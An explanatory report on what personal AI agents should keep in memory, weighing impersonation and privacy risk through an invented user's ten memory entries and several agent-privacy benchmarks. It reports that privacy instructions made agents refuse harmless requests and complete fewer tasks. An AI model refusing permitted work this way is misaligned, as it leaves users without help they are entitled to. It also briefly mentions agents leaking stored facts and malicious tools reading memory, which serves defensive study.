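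Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, describes draft guidelines that cover chatbot memory, with adoption planned for November. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that it had been in talks with several global technology companies about agents and other personalised tools. It is the lead EU regulator for these companies, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026).

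### What providers leave out

ChatGPT's memory is meant to leave out health information and other sensitive details unless the user asks it to remember them, and its cloud browser doesn't store passwords. The exception for requests matters because people do make them, as Dilys did when she asked her agent to keep the clinic's alarm code.

Excluding health details follows the usual idea of what is sensitive. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The list makes sense as a protection against discrimination, but it's a poor guide to what an impersonator could use. Of the ten entries in Dilys's agent memory, only the biopsy is clearly special-category data about her. Her Friday payments, her arrangement with Owen about the care-home fees and her nickname for Bea are not on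 the list, and each would help an impersonator more than her religion would.

### Four questions about each kind of data

A test for impersonation risk needs different questions. Would the data help someone pose as the user or one of her contacts? Does the user need the agent to keep it? Could the agent fetch it again when a task requires it? Could the user change it after a leak, as she could a password?

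An agent can often decide what not to retain by asking whether anyone needs the data, since unneeded data isn't worth even a small risk. The AEPD suggests analysing an agent's work by imagining a human assistant doing the same job, which also helps here. An assistant who books Dilys's flights would note that she prefers the aisle, but would have little reason to record which friend knows about her biopsy.

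The answers in this table are judgements based on the experiments described so far. Nobody has tested these defaults as a set.

| Kind of data | Does it help impersonation? | Does the user need it kept? | Can the agent fetch it again? | Can it be changed after a leak? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim messages | Yes, with style, facts and threads to reply to | Rarely | Yes, from the original archive | No | Keep no copies |
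| Style descriptions | Somewhat | Only if the agent writes for the user | Yes, by rereading a few messages | Hardly | Keep a short, general note at most |
| Relationship maps | Yes, by showing whom to imitate and whom to target | Partly | Partly, from the address book | No | Keep who people are, but not what they share |
| Routines | Probably, though nobody has tested timing alone | Sometimes | Mostly, from the calendar | With effort | Set an expiry date |
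| Passwords and security answers | Yes, and they may make deception unnecessary | No | Yes, from a password manager | Passwords can, true security answers can't | Refuse |
| Other people's confidences | Yes, as apparent proof of closeness | Rarely | The user can repeat them | No | Refuse |
| Finished tasks | Yes, as pretexts, for a while | Until the time for refunds or complaints has passed | Usually, from receipts and mail | No, but they go out of date | Delete on a set date |

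Verbatim messages are the easiest data for an agent to decline to retain. They contain sentences an attacker's model can copy, and the agent gains little from keeping a second copy of what is already in the mailbox.

Style descriptions are harder to rule out, because a user who lets her agent draft messages benefits from them every day, and they helped imitation only a little in tests with prompted models. A distinctive habit, such as ending with a single "x", is riskier to keep because Owen may look for it. The agent could keep a note like "informal with family" and leave Dilys to add the "x" herself. A thief with only the agent's memory then wouldn't know about the "x", but this wouldn't stop anyone who had seen one of her texts.

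An agent also needs to know some of its user's relationships to act on requests like "ask my brother if he's free on Sunday". For that request, it needs Owen's name and number, but it doesn't need to know that he sends Dilys money every month.

Security answers are worse than passwords in one respect, since users can't change facts such as their mother's maiden name. They can instead invent answers and keep them in a password manager.

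Confidences from other people deserve the strictest treatment. If Bea tells Dilys that she is thinking of leaving her husband, and Dilys's agent writes it down, Bea takes on a risk with no benefit to her, and she cannot find out about the record or delete it.

### The ten entries after the cut

For Dilys's agent, these defaults would lead to the following decisions.

| No. | Entry | Decision | What the agent still has |
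|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text to Owen | Delete | Nothing, though the text is still in her messages |
| 2 | How she writes | Shorten | "Informal with family, formal at work" |
| 3 | Swimming and when she sees her phone | Delete | Nothing, though the swim may be in her calendar |
| 4 | Friday supplier payments | Move | A reminder in a separate memory for work |
| 5 | Care-home fees | Delete | Nothing, since her bank has the records |
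| 6 | Evening messages to Bea, "Captain" | Shorten | That Bea is a friend |
| 7 | Lisbon and the spare key | Shorten and expire | The travel dates, until 19 March |
| 8 | Biopsy | Refuse | Nothing |
| 9 | Alarm code | Refuse | Nothing, because the code moves to a password manager |
| 10 | Vegetarian, aisle seat | Keep | The whole entry |

A thief who copied what is left would know that Dilys has a friend called Bea, a trip to Lisbon and some work to do on Fridays. The thief would lack the best pretexts for deceiving her and most of what would help someone pose as her to Owen. The clinic should also change the alarm code, since the agent has already stored it.

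An agent with no record of Dilys's biopsy can't keep the week of the results free for her, and it might send her a cheerful reminder to book a holiday. She should be able to overrule the default, but the agent could then ask how long to keep the information and delete it when the results arrive. The agent could refuse to store her alarm code even if she asks it to, and offer to open her password manager instead.

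### Whether agents respect limits

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents use private information only where a task needs it. Its 246 tasks ran on working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with an invented document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed useful information with private details the agent didn't need. In one example, the agent approved a colleague's code with a short comment, as instructed, but the comment also mentioned another person's upcoming absence.

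The researchers then gave the agents privacy instructions, which listed sensitive kinds of information and included worked examples.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy instructions | Tasks completed | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
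| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The instructions helped every model but lowered task success by between about two and six percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests. The improvement came largely from the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, where the number in which at least one model leaked something fell from 89 to 18. Among the other 150 tasks, it fell only from 73 to 55.

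Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models look more careful about privacy when asked about it than when they act. Their comparison appears to use task-success scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from their main results, the conclusion holds for the GPT models, though only just for GPT-4 Turbo, and reverses for both Llama models. So it isn't clear that an agent's answers about privacy predict its behaviour in either direction.

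All of these models date from 2024, and the private details came from a single document. A personal agent has much more information to draw on. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the memories of ten invented people, with about 147 facts each. The models wrote messages for about 46 situations per person, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms at an emergency room. An average situation called for about 7 of the facts, while about 84 were clearly out of place. GPT-5 labelled the facts from the viewpoints of people with three different attitudes to privacy, and *CIMemories* counted only the facts on which all three viewpoints agreed.

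Their main measure is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong. This grows with use. If a fact has the same small chance p of slipping into each message, and the messages are independent, then over n messages:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fact has a 1% chance of leaking in each message, it has a 33% chance of leaking within 40 messages. A model that seems safe in a short trial may therefore leak a good deal over a year.

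GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. The other models, also with five runs, ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o's figure was low partly because it said less, including only 44% of the facts that the tasks needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Stricter privacy instructions similarly reduced GPT-5's leaks but made its messages less complete.

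In one case, a message to a landlord about a lease mentioned the suspension of the user's nursing licence. The fact is now in another mailbox that an impersonator could break into.

The most useful result for deciding what to store comes from a smaller test with five of the invented people. The researchers kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added facts that were out of place. GPT-5 leaked steadily more, but its messages included no more of what the task needed. This is direct evidence that storing less can reduce leaks without making the agent worse at the task. The choice is harder in practice, though. The researchers knew the task when they decided which facts were out of place, but Dilys's agent has to decide in March what to store without knowing what she will ask for in June.

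*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the dataset's memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released data is unlabeled, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Tests of workplace agents found a similar conflict between usefulness and privacy. In *CI-Work*, which simulates the flow of information within companies, violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and more useful agents often had more violations. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model share stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A provider could therefore weaken a privacy limit without meaning to.

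All of these tests give the agent its information and measure what it reveals, not whether it declines to store something. Newer models may also behave better than the ones tested. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on an agent's discretion to protect facts it doesn't need to store.

### What forgetting costs

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful and helpful uses of memory in the same 18 models. For 200 questions, the stored memories included facts from an unrelated part of the user's life that shouldn't have affected the answer. For another 100, the model needed a memory to answer well.

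The median model let an unrelated memory intrude on its answers to 53% of the questions. That figure doesn't show how often the problem occurs in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately searched for combinations that made models fail and counted a failure if any of three answers went wrong.

They then gave the model only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. At a strict setting, intrusions fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model pick out relevant memories cut intrusions less, from 50% to 31%, but failures to use helpful memories also rose less, from 19% to 27%.

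Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers not to store inappropriate memories, or to stop models from reusing them indiscriminately. The filters they tested only hide memories from the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much benefit selective deletion would remove. It does show that a crude rule can remove nearly all of it.

Some models handled the trade-off much better than others. Claude Opus 4.5 let unrelated memories intrude on 18% of the questions but failed to use helpful ones only 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 let unrelated memories intrude on only 4% of the questions but failed to use helpful ones 23% of the time.

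Keeping everything doesn't guarantee good help either. *DynamicMem* (2026) simulates 15 months of a person's activity in 16 apps, about 2.2 million tokens per user. The agents in the test often failed to get the right information from this very full archive. More than 93% of the failures came from what the memory system retrieved, and the rest came from the model that wrote the answer. Careless deletion would add to these failures, since no system can retrieve a deleted record.

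A smaller memory is also less convenient. The earlier rough estimate put the added risk for someone like Dilys at about $4 a year. If she had to spend one more minute a week repeating herself, she would lose 52 minutes a year, which most people would value at more than $4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because her contacts would bear the losses, but it's still a good argument against deleting everything. It makes more sense to start by deleting what a thief would want most and Dilys would miss least, such as the alarm code and the old text to Owen.

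### Where deletion falls short

A smaller message archive may still be enough for an imitation, since Shi and colleagues had some success with only 500 examples, or about two weeks of frequent texting. A 30-day retention period would therefore do little to protect writing style. An agent has to keep almost no verbatim messages to protect it, and even then Owen's phone still has years of them. By contrast, each fact the agent deletes can leave the thief with one fewer pretext.

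Deletion also gives little protection against a thief who takes over an agent that can still open the user's mailbox. *GapLeak* (2026) similarly argues that data minimisation limits the data a web-browsing agent is allowed to use without limiting what it can reach. In the paper's tests, telling agents to stay within their limits only partly reduced disclosure and made them complete fewer tasks.

Minimisation can make this problem worse. Several defaults in the retention table assume that the agent can fetch information again, which requires a connection to wherever it is stored. An agent that has stored "aisle seat" can book a flight without reading any mail, while one that has to look up the preference needs access to old bookings. For harmless facts, a stored note is probably safer than a permanent connection.

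For everything else, limits on storage need to be combined with limits on access. Dilys could let the agent read this month's calendar but not her whole mailbox, or connect her mail for one task and disconnect it afterwards. The AEPD advises against permanent authorisations. That advice would be easier to follow if providers made temporary access the default, because few people will remember to disconnect an account.

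Summaries can also preserve what the user thought she had deleted. If Dilys deletes the chat about the biopsy, a summary of that week may still mention it. If she deletes the summary too, the agent could work out much of it again from a hospital appointment and a message about taking the morning off.

A partial solution is to record where each memory came from, so that deleting a chat also deletes everything the agent derived from it. The AEPD recommends that organisations catalogue an agent's memory and make it searchable and erasable, which would help. It also warns that activity logs can collect the text of requests from many tasks in one place. Where one component handles several kinds of work, the AEPD advises that its logs record each request's source and type, but not its content. If a provider's deletion process doesn't cover the logs, a copy can remain after a user deletes every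 memory on the settings page.

### Protecting what the agent keeps

A personal agent has to keep some information about its user, and a provider could argue that good security makes it unnecessary to decline to keep the rest, but how far this is true depends on the attacker.

Encryption protects an agent's memory on a stolen laptop or in a copied backup, provided the thief doesn't also have the key. It does much less against malware on a computer the user has unlocked, because the agent has to decrypt its memory to use it. In the February theft from an OpenClaw user, the malware took the device's private key along with the memory files, so encrypting them with a key kept in the same folder would not have protected them. Keeping the key in a separate chip would help against malware that only copies files, but malware that can run the agent could still use it to read the memory.

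A provider could also encrypt memories with a key that only the user's device holds. Someone who broke into the company's servers would get unreadable data, and so would a court that ordered the company to hand over the memories. But the company could no longer sort and update memories on its servers in the usual way, which is how ChatGPT's newer memory works.

Storing an agent's memory on the user's device removes the central collection that could expose many users at once, but it puts the memory where infostealers operate. A partner or colleague who can unlock the machine may also find local files easier to open than an online account. For someone who shares a home computer, memory on a provider's servers with a separate login could be safer.

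Separate memories would limit the damage from any single failure. Providers usually separate one user from another, which doesn't stop a malicious tool, as Gao and colleagues showed, but separation within one user's memory might do more. If Dilys's agent kept work, family and health apart, a bad tool for paying suppliers couldn't obtain anything about Bea. The AEPD recommends that organisations divide memory by purpose, case and user. The separation would have to be technical, since an instruction not to look in the other memory would rely on the same discretion that failed in the privacy tests. It would also make the agent somewhat less useful, because plans often cross these boundaries. For example, a hospital appointment affects the clinic's rota.

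Requiring the user's approval before an agent sends a message protects the user's contacts more than it protects the agent's memory. The AEPD lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring a person's approval. It adds that supervision works only if the person has enough time and information and doesn't simply trust the machine. Users who approve thirty messages a day will probably stop reading them, and many will turn off the approval requests, as most users of ChatGPT's health feature did. It may be better to ask less often but always require approval for a message to a new recipient, a request for money or a change of bank details.

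A thief with the user's login can give this approval too, unless it has to come from another device. Requiring approval on Dilys's phone would stop someone who had stolen only her laptop session, but not a thief who writes to Owen from an unfamiliar number, because that message never passes through the agent.

### Confirmation through a second channel

Owen can protect himself against that message by calling his sister before he sends money, using the number he already has for her rather than one in the message. This works even if the thief imitates her style perfectly and knows everything in her agent's memory.

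The second channel has to be one the agent can't use. If Dilys's agent handles both her mail and her texts, someone who controls it can confirm a fraudulent email by text from her real number. A phone call is better, as long as the agent doesn't answer her calls. Voice imitation is a danger mainly if the thief calls Owen, since a call Owen makes should reach his sister's phone.

The thief may choose a time when she can't answer. Owen then has to wait, even if the thief says the message is urgent. If he knows that she swims on Tuesdays, he can at least understand why she might not be answering.

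The family could also agree on a code word for emergencies. They should choose it in person and never type it, so that it doesn't end up in a message archive or an agent's memory. If the code word leaks, they can easily replace it, unlike the secret of the biopsy. The clinic can use a similar rule for payments. If a supplier sends new bank details, someone calls the number on an old invoice before changing anything.

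Confirming requests with the supposed sender reduces losses from every kind of impersonator, including those who have never seen an agent's memory. If contacts checked a random half of fraudulent requests for money, and every check exposed the fraud, they would prevent half of the frauds that would otherwise succeed. In practice, people probably check the requests that already look suspicious, so the most convincing ones would get through more often. An agent could help by reminding its user to call the supposed sender whenever a message asks for money or new payment details. It could do this from the message alone, without storing anything about the relationship.

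The habit is harder to apply to smaller requests. Bea won't call Dilys before opening every link, and a message about the biopsy may worry her enough to open its link immediately. Confirmation also doesn't protect information a thief can use without writing to anyone, such as the alarm code.
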